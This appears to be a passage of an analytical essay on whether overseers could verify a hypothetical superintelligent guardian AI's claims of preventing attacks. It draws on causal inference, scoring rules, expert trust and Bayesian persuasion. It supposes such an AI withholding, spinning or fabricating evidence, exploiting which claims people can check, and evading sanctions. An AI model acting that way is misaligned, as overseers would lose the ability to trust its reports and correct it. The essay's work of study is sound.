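Suppose the experiment has established that 20 per cent of such threats become attacks when nobody acts. The agency then returns to using its judgment and acts on the 100 of 200 new threats that look worst. Of the 100 it ignores, 4 become attacks. About 40 of the 200 would have become attacks without any action, so about 36 of those were among the 100 it acted on. If 5 attacks still follow in that group, the agency prevented between 31 and 36. Each claim to have prevented an attack is now 33 to 38 per cent likely to be true, about twice as likely as before, because the agency is good at picking which threats to act on.

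Skill at choosing targets can therefore make an individual claim more credible, which should favour a guardian. But the calculation still depends on the 20 per cent figure, which the principals could learn only from threats that nobody had tried to stop.

### What evidence about mechanism adds

Investigators usually know more than how often attacks happen. They may know that officers entered the laboratory, found the culture and destroyed it. Each confirmed step seems to strengthen the claim. Dawid and colleagues ask by how much, assuming that the action works only through a known chain of steps and that researchers have measured how strongly each step affects the next.

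The agency's figures fit a simple chain of this kind. Suppose that officers find and seize a weapon in 75 of every 100 raids, that a seizure always prevents an attack, and that a raid that finds nothing has no effect. One fifth of the other 25 threats then become attacks, which gives the 5 attacks in the example. If the records show a seizure, the chance that the raid prevented an attack rises from 16 to 20 per cent, since one in five of those threats would have become an attack. If officers found nothing, the chance falls to zero.

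Under Dawid and colleagues' formulas, no evidence along a chain of this sort can put the lower limit above 20 per cent at the agency's rates. If reviewers confirm every step, the upper limit cannot exceed 25 per cent. Even with a very large number of equally strong links, all confirmed, the range would be about 17 to 19 per cent. Such evidence mostly confirms that the raid had its intended effects. The main doubt is whether an attack was coming, and the condition of the freezer after the raid is little evidence of that.

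Evidence about mechanism is much better at refuting claims than at proving them. Social scientists distinguish a "smoking gun", which would nearly prove a claim, from a "hoop", which a claim must pass through. Dawid and colleagues conclude that evidence about mechanism can supply hoops but not smoking guns. Similarly, the Senate staff could use dates to rule out the CIA's account of Padilla's arrest, but a correct sequence of dates would not have shown that the interrogation was necessary.

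Reviewers of a claim of prevention can still learn more by checking a step that could easily have failed than by confirming that the raid took place, which adds little. Another of Dawid and colleagues' examples shows why. In it, 121 dominoes stand in a row, somebody knocks over the first, and the last is later found down. The chance that the first brought down the last is at least 46.1 per cent. Finding the second domino down raises that minimum only to 46.3 per cent, because everyone expected it to be down. Finding the middle one down raises it to 50.1 per cent.

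Facts about the threat before anyone acted can be far more informative. Suppose that groups which have bought a certain kind of aerosol equipment always attack if nobody stops them. If the agency raids such a group and no attack follows, its claim to have prevented one is certainly true. Dawid and colleagues show that a fact of this kind can raise the probability to 100 per cent. Such facts can also discredit a claim, as when the Senate staff found that Padilla's bomb plan came from a satirical article. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even an incomplete account of what causes what can narrow Tian and Pearl's range.

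It is hard to establish that such groups always attack. Investigators could learn this by watching groups that bought the equipment and that nobody stopped, but that again requires unprotected cases. Otherwise they must rely on a theory of how plotters behave, and the claim is then only as reliable as the theory.

### Scoring forecasts about the road not taken

Before anybody acts, the principals could try to get honest answers by asking experts, or the agency itself, how likely an attack is if officers move in and how likely it is if they do not, and then rewarding accurate forecasts. This works for ordinary questions if the reward follows a strictly proper scoring rule, under which forecasters maximise their expected score only by reporting what they believe. Statisticians have known such rules for decades.

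But here somebody chooses an action after hearing the forecasts. Only the forecast for that action can be checked against a result, and the others become counterfactuals, as Chen, Kash and colleagues put it in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. That gives experts a reason to lie. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first pointed this out for a single expert. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) work through a market version, in which each expert earns a reward for improving on the previous forecast.

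In one example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert reports honestly on solar but says wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the expert collects a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

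Othman and Sandholm showed that if the decision maker always takes a definite action in response to the forecasts, no scoring rule can make honesty strictly the best policy for a single expert across all the actions. Chen and colleagues prove that strict incentives for honesty in markets likewise require every action to have some chance of being chosen. If the decision maker is certain to intervene, and two experts disagree only about what would happen if it didn't, any given report earns both of them the same expected score, so the scoring cannot reward both for telling the truth.

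Randomisation removes the problem. The decision maker can give its preferred action a probability as close to one as it likes if it divides each score by the probability of the action taken. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam paper. If any question might be marked, and the assistant gives more weight to questions that were less likely to be chosen, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

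For a protector, this means sometimes letting a threat run. Suppose that each threat would kill ten million people if nobody acted, and that acting would stop it. If the agency stood aside at random 1 per cent of the time, an average of 100,000 people would die per threat (0.01 × 10,000,000). Evidence would also accumulate slowly, because the agency would need about 10,000 threats to collect 100 unprotected ones. In the example with 200 threats, 20 attacks occurred in the half that the agency left alone. If each had killed ten million people, 200 million would have died.

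A smaller probability reduces the expected loss of life but creates other problems. At one in ten million, the expected loss is one life per threat, but the principals would almost never see an unprotected outcome, and they would have to multiply the score by ten million when they did. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes the equivalent scaling for traded contracts. A contract that would normally pay a dollar must pay a dollar divided by the probability of the chosen action, so at 1 per cent it pays 100 dollars. Forecasters must also trust that the decision maker might take any of the actions. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to risk a bad action may not be credible, and few people would believe that a government would let a pandemic start because of a random number.

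The expected deaths from standing aside depend on the size of the threat, not on the protector's intelligence. If a threat would kill ten people, standing aside 1 per cent of the time means an average of 0.1 deaths per threat, which a government might accept for some minor threats. A spy agency that specialised in pathogens capable of killing ten million people would find the expected deaths as prohibitive as a guardian would.

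### Ways to avoid standing aside

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative: ask a single expert for a recommendation and pay that expert a share of the benefit. The expert then wants the best result and will recommend the best action, so nobody needs to randomise. This may be enough for deciding what to do about a threat. But the expert has no comparable reason to be accurate about the actions they didn't recommend, and a claim of prevention is about what would have happened under one of those actions. A government could therefore get excellent protection and still have no reliable figure for how many attacks it had avoided.

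*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes another exception. If experts report at the same time, without seeing one another's reports, each may be unsure which action the combined reports will lead to. That uncertainty can replace a random choice, so the decision maker can follow a fixed rule. This would probably not help when someone is obviously preparing a mass killing, since every expert would know that the protector was going to act.

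All these schemes assume that the experts care only about their rewards. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, drops that assumption. In his example, a mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. The mayor can offset this with a suitable payment, but has to know how much the forecaster stands to gain. If the mayor has only a rough idea, Boutilier's method can limit how far the forecast will stray from the truth but cannot guarantee honesty. A guardian whose mandate is up for renewal could have a similar stake in the answer, and its size may be unknown.

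The most promising solution is proxy forecasting, in which experts predict something the principal can check instead of the outcome. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes a scheme in which the principal privately holds a signal that correlates with how good an action is. Experts forecast that signal and the principal scores them against it, so their scores do not depend on the decision. The principal can then always take the action that looks best. A principal without a signal can get one from an adviser who receives a share of the benefit, or by comparing two experts' reports.

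In the pathogen case, the principals could test one of the guardian's predictions without letting the plotters go. They could have their own laboratory test a sample from the freezer and keep the result sealed. Before unsealing the result, they would ask the guardian how likely the sample was to infect human cells, then score the answer against the test.

Wang and Pfeiffer tested their first scheme in a simulation. Three computer agents and a principal received signals about two possible actions, and each signal was right two thirds of the time. After about five million rounds, the principal chose as well as an ideal reasoner with access to every signal. The result is encouraging, but the setting was very simple, and the study did not include tests on people or complex decisions. The scheme also requires that the principal's signal be independent of the experts' signals and that the experts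 not collude with whoever supplies it, so a test that the guardian designed, run on a sample that it delivered, would not qualify.

A more basic limit is that the sealed test shows whether the culture was infectious, but not whether the plotters would have released it or whether somebody else would have stopped them. To infer the unprotected outcome from this proxy, the principals must know how the two are related. The simulated principal learned how signals related to results by trying actions and watching what followed, but a real principal who always intervened would never see an unprotected result to learn from. Principals can use proxies to catch a guardian that misdescribes the testable parts of a threat, and a good record on those parts may be some reason to trust it on the rest, but they must still rely on judgment to decide what would have happened without the intervention.

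Srinivasan and colleagues go further by requiring no checkable result. In their self-resolving market, forecasters report one after another, the market closes at a random moment, and most of them earn rewards according to how well they anticipated the final forecast. That forecast stands in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen all the previous reports. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster gains by lying if the others are honest. They list the effects of policies among the questions such a market could address.

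The proof needs many informed forecasters who share the same prior beliefs and whose evidence is independent given the true answer. Brown and McCormick (2026) also conclude in *Carroll Mechanisms* that these markets are truthful only if the participants share a prior. The independence condition would be hard to meet with a guardian. If all the forecasters got their evidence from its files, an error or a lie in the files would mislead them all in the same direction, and the last forecaster would repeat it with more confidence.

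### A protector that leaves nothing to compare

Spy agencies miss plots, run out of staff, and operate in some countries but not others. Reviewers can look at what happened in the many cases these agencies left unprotected, although the comparison is never as clean as an experiment. A guardian might leave no such cases, because its purpose would be to act early and everywhere.

Tian and Pearl's results can be used to calculate how much uncertainty remains about what would have happened without protection. Suppose a protector acts on 60 of every 100 threats, and 8 of the 40 it ignores become attacks. Without assuming that the two groups are alike, the principals can conclude only that between 8 and 68 attacks would have happened without protection. That range includes the 8 attacks that occurred, plus 0 to 60 from the threats the protector acted on. The width of the range equals the share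 of threats that the protector acts on. When it acts on all 100, the range runs from 0 to 100, and the records are compatible both with a protector that prevented many attacks and with one that prevented none.

Disclosure may settle even less when a threat is unique. The example assumed 200 similar threats, but there are no earlier cases to compare with the first engineered virus of a new type or the first hostile AI. Any probability for what such a threat would have done has to come from a theory of how it works. Experiments on other threats may support that theory, but they don't test it on the new one.

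Neither problem requires superhuman ability. An island might have a reef at the mouth of its only harbour and a law that has required every ship to take a local pilot for fifty years. If no ship has hit the reef in that time, nobody can tell from the pilots' logbooks how many would have sunk without a pilot, even though the pilots are ordinary people and anyone can read the logbooks. Accident records from before the law would help, unless ships had changed a great deal since. Governments could estimate how many local attacks even a superhuman guardian prevented if they gave it responsibility for half the world's regions, chosen at random, kept the old agencies in the rest, and compared the two halves. They would learn less about pandemics, because those spread between regions.

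Comparison cases are lost because the protector has a monopoly and complete coverage. A human world government with enough cameras and police could also eliminate them, and the surveillance system Bostrom sketches might come close. Full disclosure would not restore them, whether the protector is human or superhuman, so this part of the difficulty doesn't support the view that a guardian's superior intelligence makes its claims different in kind.

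Ability does matter indirectly, because it makes complete coverage more likely. A guardian that could see every plot would have little reason to leave any alone, and it might replace the police forces and informers who would otherwise have found some of them. In the Headley and Moalin cases, reviewers could ask whether someone else had supplied the first tip or would have found the suspect anyway. After years with a single guardian, there might be no one else who could have done either.

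A more capable protector can also intervene earlier, when there is less evidence to examine. If each remaining step of a plot has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, an attack one step away is 80 per cent likely, but an attack six steps away is only about 26 per cent likely. Stopping plots earlier may well be safer, but more of the protector's claims to have prevented an attack will be false, and the evidence will be a few purchases and conversations rather than a culture in a freezer.

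Governments could preserve some comparison cases if they planned for them before the guardian took over. They could introduce it region by region, have it stand aside at random on minor threats, and keep detailed records of how often each kind of threat led to harm in the years before it started. None of this would show what would have happened if the guardian had not stepped in on a particular occasion. It would give governments a base rate for how often threats lead to harm without the guardian, which they could not recover later by asking it for more files.

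The guardian would not observe the unprotected outcome either. With only the statistics, an honest guardian would have to report a range like 16 to 21 per cent. It could do better if it understood the plotters well enough to predict what they would have done, since that kind of fact about a threat can settle a claim. But even if the prediction were excellent, the principals would have to judge the model behind it.

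## When the evidence is open but cannot be understood

A guardian could hand over its whole model of the plotters and every purchase record and air sample behind it. Premise 3 is that the principals still could not judge the claim, because they could not understand the material.

### What openness has to achieve

In the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a working group that included the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that merely disclosing data has very little value. The group said that data should be accessible, so that people can find them, intelligible to those who want to scrutinise them, and reusable by others. Data should also be assessable, meaning that readers can judge how reliable the claims are and whether the people making them are competent and free of hidden interests. A member of the group wrote in *an intelligently open enterprise* (2012) that large-scale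 disclosure usually cannot meet all these conditions, and that preparing data properly for scrutiny costs between 1 and 10 per cent of research funding.

The dates in the Padilla case met every condition once the Senate staff had clearance. But people can understand a statement without being able to assess it, as with the earlier one about a courier visiting the laboratory.

People can also assess evidence to some extent without understanding it. A patient who cannot read a scan can still find out whether the radiologist is qualified and whether he or she earns more by recommending surgery. So even if premise 3 is right that the principals could not understand the guardian's evidence, they might still be able to judge the claim.

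One of the Royal Society's examples shows how this usually works. In September 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment found that neutrinos seemed to have travelled the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory in Italy faster than light. They published the results in unusual detail, and physicists wrote more than 200 papers trying to explain or debunk them. The team later announced two possible timing faults, one of them in a fibre-optic cable, and measurements with four separate instruments showed that the neutrinos had not travelled faster than light. Most people could not have followed any of those papers, but they had good reason to accept the outcome because many physicists could. If nobody can follow a guardian's reasoning, publishing it will not produce this kind of debate.

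The guardian could offer a simpler explanation. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill uses school league tables to illustrate the danger of simplifying. Parents can read the tables easily, but the tables may treat exam marks in every subject as equivalent, though many people doubt that they are. The principals would understand a plain-language summary of the guardian's reasoning, but to know whether it left out anything important, they would have to compare it with the reasoning they could not follow.

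### A drone's sensors and an ant's concepts

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives an example of open evidence that only one party can read. A drone streams its camera and LiDAR feeds to a human. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and produces a set of points. The human and the AI observe the same data, but the human cannot interpret the points, so the AI may have much better estimates of the shape and distance of nearby objects.

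The drone has disclosed everything, and the capability gap that remains is easy to close. Software can turn LiDAR points into a picture, and a human who doubts the AI's estimate of the distance to a wall can use a tape measure. Another example in the paper is Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But nobody can observe what the plotters would have done without the raid.

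The example is also mild. The paper sets aside differences in mathematical and logical skill and assumes that everyone makes the best possible use of their model of the world, which a guardian's overseers could not do.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines a much wider gap. The chapter consists partly of fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants under various restrictions. In one, the humans may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless against a fungus. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

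In a third memoir, the humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed the animals on huge farms, drop them beside the ants' colonies and spear them. To the ants, each killing would look like a clear case of prevention. They could not discover the trick by asking for more records, because they have no concept of an anteater farm. By contrast, the Senate staff knew to ask when Abu Zubaydah had talked, because they understood what an interrogation was and how the CIA might have exaggerated its results.

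Conitzer considers whether the real gap might be much smaller, with an AI understanding every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. Conitzer doubts that anyone can be confident of this, and notes that a century of quantum physics has produced little intuitive understanding of it.

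Quantum physics also supports the opposite conclusion, since physicists successfully test its predictions without that intuition. Humans can also write, define new terms and build instruments, so it is far from obvious that they would be as helpless before a guardian as ants are before humans. The analogy illustrates incomprehensible evidence, but it assumes a gap as large as the one premise 3 has to establish.

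### Rost's argument from comparable minds

Rost argues more systematically that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. John Rawls held that governments must justify their power with reasons citizens can assess. Philip Pettit held that people are free only if they can effectively contest the decisions of those with power over them, so they must be able to recognise an arbitrary decision. Joseph Raz required less, holding that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Even then, people must be able to judge its results.

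Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might be unable to follow an AI's reasoning. The first is opacity, which means they lack access to the reasoning or the tools to interpret it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, although its developer kept the method secret. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so people could have understood it if the developer had disclosed it. The second is incomprehensibility, which means people could not follow the reasoning even with complete access. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read but not incomprehensible, because a diligent reader thinks much as the judge does.

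Rost expects that humans would not be able to understand a superintelligent authority's reasoning. The authority's advantage would come from mental operations that humans cannot perform, and it would lose that advantage if it had to reason only in ways they could follow.

People may be unable to understand how a guardian finds a plot, but they could still check some of the evidence it offers afterwards. Police officers can open a freezer without knowing how the guardian chose the address, much as a computer can verify a proof that nobody can read. The counterfactual part of the claim is harder to check, because the main evidence may be the guardian's own model of what forty people would have done. Reviewers could use their own knowledge of how people behave to debate what Hassan Ghul would have said under gentler questioning, but they might have nothing useful to say about a prediction based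 on patterns no human could recognise.

Rost's account of how oversight would break down starts with central banks. Many democracies let an independent bank set interest rates but hold it to account through transparency, answerability and sanctions. The bank publishes minutes and holds press conferences, its leaders must testify to legislators, and politicians can replace them. If the minutes are obscure, legislators can still ask good questions and appoint someone better.

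Rost argues that these checks would fail together under a superintelligent authority, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge performance. The overseers could not understand the records or evaluate the testimony, so they would not know when a sanction was deserved. The AI might also be able to evade the sanctions.

Several checks together catch fewer bad decisions if they tend to fail at the same time. Suppose each of three checks misses a bad decision half the time. If they fail independently, a bad decision gets past all three one time in eight. If they always fail together, it gets past them half the time, even though each check is as reliable as before.

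The central bank example also suggests a solution. Rost notes that most legislators could not assess the bank's models alone, but they have staff economists to help them. Legislators only need to be able to hire someone about as capable as the bankers. Likewise, a guardian's principals would not need to match the guardian if they had a trustworthy checker that did, which is why the argument depends so much on premise 5. Without such a checker, governments might still be able to switch the guardian off, but they would be as likely to punish a true claim as a false one.

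Accountability is one of six standards in Rost's framework, and the overall verdict is less absolute than it first appears:

| Standard | What it requires | What Rost thinks a solution depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the justification for its power | New political theory |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | New political theory |
| Accountability | It must explain itself and face consequences | Technical progress |
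| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Technical progress |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels cannot | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Its failure does not bring down the whole system | Better institutions |

Rost accepts that if the AI's reasoning turned out to be opaque but not incomprehensible, the legitimacy problem would become a technical one too. The case for a difference in kind therefore depends on the reasoning being incomprehensible, which Rost infers from the AI's superior ability but does not demonstrate.

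Rost also suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by its outcomes. That would suit an AI that managed traffic or electricity supplies, but not one that monitored risks to human survival, where success usually looks the same as if there had been no danger.

### Relying on experts one cannot follow

Legislators who fund codebreaking cannot follow cryptanalysis, but they may still be able to judge a codebreaking agency. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that relying on experts whose evidence one cannot understand is rational. He believes that relativity is correct but, having failed to master first-year calculus, suspects that he may never understand the evidence for it. His belief is still justified if he has good reasons to think that physicists have good reasons for it. People who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would have cruder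 and less reliable beliefs.

Even experts depend on one another in this way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that mattered. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not know how the team got a given number in the paper. If reasoning counted as incomprehensible whenever no single person could follow all of it, much of modern science would be incomprehensible.

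This is a strong reply to premise 3. Hardwig's argument does not require the expert to be human, so the principals could rationally believe a guardian they did not understand if they had good reasons to think it had good reasons.

It is hard to see how the guardian's principals would get those reasons. In Hardwig's account, a layperson checks one expert by asking others. Hardwig accepts that laypeople may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or lying, and observes that bad faith matters less among peers because "they will be found out". For each part of the physics experiment, someone on the team or in a rival laboratory could have caught a mistake. If the guardian has no peers, its principals have more reason to worry about bad faith and less chance of discovering it.

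### Goldman's signs when there is only one expert

Goldman wrote about laypeople choosing between two rival experts. Not all of his five signs of a trustworthy expert work when the guardian is the only expert.

When two experts disagree, laypeople can learn something from seeing which one answers the other's objections. A guardian would have no opponent of similar ability, so it would presumably win any debate with humans whether it was right or wrong. Winning would confirm its expertise, but the principals are mainly unsure whether it is honest.

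Agreement among experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Let *H* be the claim, and suppose that experts *X* and *Y* both accept it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of *H* by

[P(*X* accepts | *H*) / P(*X* accepts | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* accepts | *H*, *X* accepts) / P(*Y* accepts | not *H*, *X* accepts)].

With the earlier figures of 90 and 10 per cent, one expert's agreement raises the principals' confidence from 30 to about 79 per cent, and a second, independent expert's raises it to about 97 per cent. If *Y* always repeats what *X* says, the second fraction is 1 and their confidence stays at 79 per cent. A thousand copies of the guardian would therefore add nothing if they all worked from the same files and always reached the same answer.

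The philosopher David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about experts who are not independent does not hold in general, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. This objection matters more for human followers, who may exercise some judgment of their own, than for identical copies, which would accept the guardian's false claims as readily as its true ones.

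Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman points out that they ultimately depend on other experts, who certify that a candidate has mastered the methods and basic facts of a field. Human examiners could test a guardian's knowledge of virology, but could not certify methods that none of them understood.

Evidence about interests is more useful, because a layperson can often use it without knowing the subject. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of reports sponsored by nonprofits had unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Principals could similarly discount what a guardian said when its mandate was up for renewal. But they know what drug companies want from a study. An AI's aims depend on its training and may be hard to discover, so finding no obvious motive would be weak evidence that it had none.

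Track records also remain partly useful. A guardian could predict where the police would find a hidden laboratory, and repeated success would be excellent evidence of its competence. Goldman gives the example of the moon landing, which was very unlikely to succeed by luck because hardly any of the indefinitely many ways to attempt it would have worked. But when a guardian acts and no attack follows, luck is a reasonable explanation, since 80 of the 100 threats that the agency ignored in the earlier example also led to no attack.

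Goldman also says that laypeople can recognise a good repairer because a treated machine recovers faster than untreated ones. A guardian that intervened everywhere would leave no untreated cases to compare. Rost adds that a much more capable agent could anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge its record. Trust in the guardian's competence, earned on other subjects, therefore seems to carry over fairly well to claimed preventions, but trust in its honesty carries over much less, because the guardian would know which of its statements people could check.

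O'Neill says people need evidence about someone's honesty, competence, reliability and motivation before they can trust them sensibly. A guardian could easily demonstrate its competence, and could show that it was reliable on matters people can check. Its honesty about everything else, and its motives, would be much harder to establish.

The same problem arises with a spy agency that lets no outsider see its files. The agency is the only expert on its own operations, so arguments, agreement and credentials do little to help its principals judge its claims. When it opens its files, a cleared virologist or cryptanalyst can disagree with it, and those signs become useful again. Opening a guardian's files would help in the same way only if someone or something else could understand them.

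### Whether a gradual gap can become a difference in kind

One objection to Rost's argument concerns the term "radical" asymmetry, which Rost applies when overseers can no longer evaluate an agent well enough to sustain the checks that work on existing institutions. These checks fail under radical asymmetry by definition, so the term does not explain why they fail. Similarly, calling a bridge's load "excessive" does not explain its collapse if "excessive" means heavy enough to make it collapse.

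Rost answers a related charge, that an AI defined as smarter than everyone was bound to fail standards drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. Rost adds that whenever the AI fails a standard, people should ask whether the fault lies with the AI or with a theory based on the assumption of comparable minds.

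These replies are reasonable, but the definition is still circular. The varied verdicts on courts and banks show that the framework can tell human institutions apart, but not that a guardian would be beyond evaluation. To show the latter, researchers would have to measure the capability gap separately, for instance by performance on tests, and then see how often oversight succeeded at each size of gap.

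However, Rost's claim that the checks would fail together is not circular. The definition is only that overseers cannot evaluate the agent well enough. Rost gives the further argument needed to show that transparency, answerability and sanctions all depend on that ability.

A second objection is that the gap between humans and AI could widen gradually, with no point at which a difference of degree becomes one of kind. Rost agrees that there is no sharp threshold but argues that the widening gap has a distinctive effect, because it removes the shared condition that kept the checks independent.

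The lack of a sharp line does not settle the matter, but checks can also lose their independence gradually. Three checks could fail together slightly more often each year, and governments could compensate for a while by adding more. Rost has described an important way for oversight to get worse, but has not shown that it reaches a point where no amount of extra effort would help.

Whether there is such a point probably depends less on the size of the gap than on whether people can divide the guardian's reasoning into parts. Suppose an argument has a billion steps, each simple enough for a trained reader to check. Someone who checked 1,000 steps a day, 250 days a year, for forty years would get through 10 million. No one person could read the whole argument, but 100 people could check it over their careers, much as Hardwig's physicists divided up their experiment. A longer argument would need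 more readers or better tools, which is a difference of degree. But extra readers would not help with a step that no human could grasp.

A detective's case against the plotters divides easily into separate claims: they bought the equipment, rented a laboratory and told a friend what they intended to do. A prediction based on a billion faint correlations might also divide, but less usefully, because people could check each piece of the arithmetic without learning whether the model had given each correlation the right weight. They would normally learn that by testing the model's predictions against what happened. They could do this for everyday behaviour, such as who moves house or changes jobs. But to test the most important prediction, that these plotters would have gone through with a mass killing, people would need similar plotters whom nobody had stopped.

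## Evidence chosen, interpreted or made by the claimant

Premise 4 is that the guardian can produce evidence that convinces the principals whether or not its claim is true. It could show them only the favourable evidence, give them a misleading interpretation of all the evidence, or fabricate the records. Full disclosure stops a claimant from withholding evidence but not from misinterpreting it, and it helps little when the claimant has written the records to deceive.

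### Withholding evidence

If a claimant can only withhold evidence, sceptical listeners can often force it to show all of it, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained in 1981.

Suppose that many agencies each hold a file about something they claim to have prevented. Anyone who reads a file can work out how likely the claim is to be true, and these likelihoods are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. An agency can keep its file closed but cannot alter it. If the principals assumed that closed files were average, at 50 per cent, every agency with a better file would open it. The files still closed would then average 25 per cent, so agencies with files between 25 and 50 per cent would open theirs too. This continues until only the worthless files are closed, and the principals can treat an agency's refusal to open its file as an admission that the file is worthless.

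The argument works only if the principals know that the file exists and the agency has no innocent reason to withhold it. Spy agencies do have such a reason, since publishing a file might expose an informer. But an agency can show the file to cleared reviewers without publishing it, which largely removes this excuse.

The argument also assumes that nobody can fake a file. If an agency with a worthless file can easily write an excellent one, every agency will show an excellent file, and the principals will learn nothing from the files.

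A claimant can gain without faking anything, by choosing which evidence is produced. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what the listener will learn. Suppose the principals are 30 per cent confident in each of 100 claims and will renew a mandate only if they are at least 50 per cent confident. The guardian picks a laboratory test that confirms all 30 true claims and also 30 of the 70 false ones. A confirmed claim is then 50 per cent likely to be true, so the principals renew in 60 cases out of 100, even though they know how the test works and see every result. They could avoid this by choosing the test themselves.

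*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used this theory to test how well AI models persuade. One model tried to shift another's opinion on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, raised the listener's support by an average of 0.23 points with a single message and 1.27 points when it could adapt over several rounds. The listener was a small language model, so the result is better evidence of the persuader's skill than of how easily people would be persuaded.

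### How a false interpretation wins

Even when the whole file is open, the claimant can still tell people what it means. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) analyses a persuader who cannot change the data and can only propose a way of interpreting them, called a model. A model specifies how likely the data would have been if the claim were true and if it were false.

The listener starts with a prior belief about the claim and usually a model of their own. They adopt whichever model makes the data most probable, given that prior belief, and then use it to update the belief by Bayes' rule.

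In the main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor correctly assumes that the entrepreneur has had the same chance of success throughout, and estimates a 57 per cent chance that the sixth company will succeed. A persuader says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies matter, which raises the estimate to 80 per cent. The observed record has a probability of 1.7 per cent under the true model and 8.3 per cent under the persuader's false model, so the investor adopts the persuader's.

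The persuader has an advantage because they can fit the story to the record after seeing it. But they cannot make the investor believe anything they like, because a story that changes beliefs a lot tends to fit the data badly. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody could persuade a basketball fan that one successful free throw reveals the next LeBron James. A theory that only players like James make free throws would be a very poor fit with what the fan sees, because successful free throws are common and such players are very rare.

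### The limit on belief

This trade-off leads to a simple limit. Let *p* be the listener's prior probability that a claim is true. A proposed model gives the record a probability *t* if the claim is true and *f* if it is false. The model's fit is

*F* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If the listener adopts the model, Bayes' rule makes their new belief *pt*/*F*. Since *t* cannot exceed 1, the new belief cannot exceed *p*/*F*. The listener adopts the model only if it fits at least as well as their own, whose fit is *F*₀. So

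new belief ≤ *p*/*F*₀.

Suppose the principals think there is a 5 per cent chance that a group would have released a pathogen. If the disclosed record has a probability of 8 per cent under their own model, the guardian can raise their belief to at most 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. To reach that figure, it would have to claim that plotters always leave a record like this and that innocent groups do so about 3 per cent of the time. If the record has a probability of 50 per cent under their model, the guardian can raise their belief to only 10 per cent, so the more probable they already find the record, the less the guardian can mislead them.

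The limit on persuasion depends on the listener and the record, not on the persuader's intelligence. A guardian might be better than a human lawyer at finding the story that reaches this limit, but it could not exceed it.

But a guardian might disclose a much larger record, which can loosen the limit. Suppose the principals' model gives each ambiguous document a 50 per cent chance of looking as it does, independently of the others. The limit is then 10 per cent with one document, 20 per cent with two, 40 per cent with three and 80 per cent with four. With five, the model gives the whole record a probability of about 3 per cent, which is below the principals' prior of 5 per cent, so the limit disappears. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove more generally that if there is enough ambiguous data and listeners will accept any reading of it, a persuader can induce any belief that the unambiguous data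 does not rule out.

Unambiguous records limit how a claimant can interpret the evidence. In the Padilla file that Senate staff reviewed, the arrest was in May and the interrogation was in August, so nobody could interpret the file to show that the interrogation led to the arrest. A billion purchase records and air samples would contain some facts this clear, but the guardian's case would rest mostly on patterns that are open to interpretation.

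The principals might also have no model of their own for such patterns. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare this to a patient who cannot read a test result without a doctor and so finds any explanation more compelling than none. In their mathematics, *F*₀ is then close to zero and the limit disappears. So if premise 3 is right that the principals cannot understand the guardian's evidence, premise 4 becomes much more plausible. But patients face the same problem with human doctors, and they usually protect themselves by getting a second opinion.

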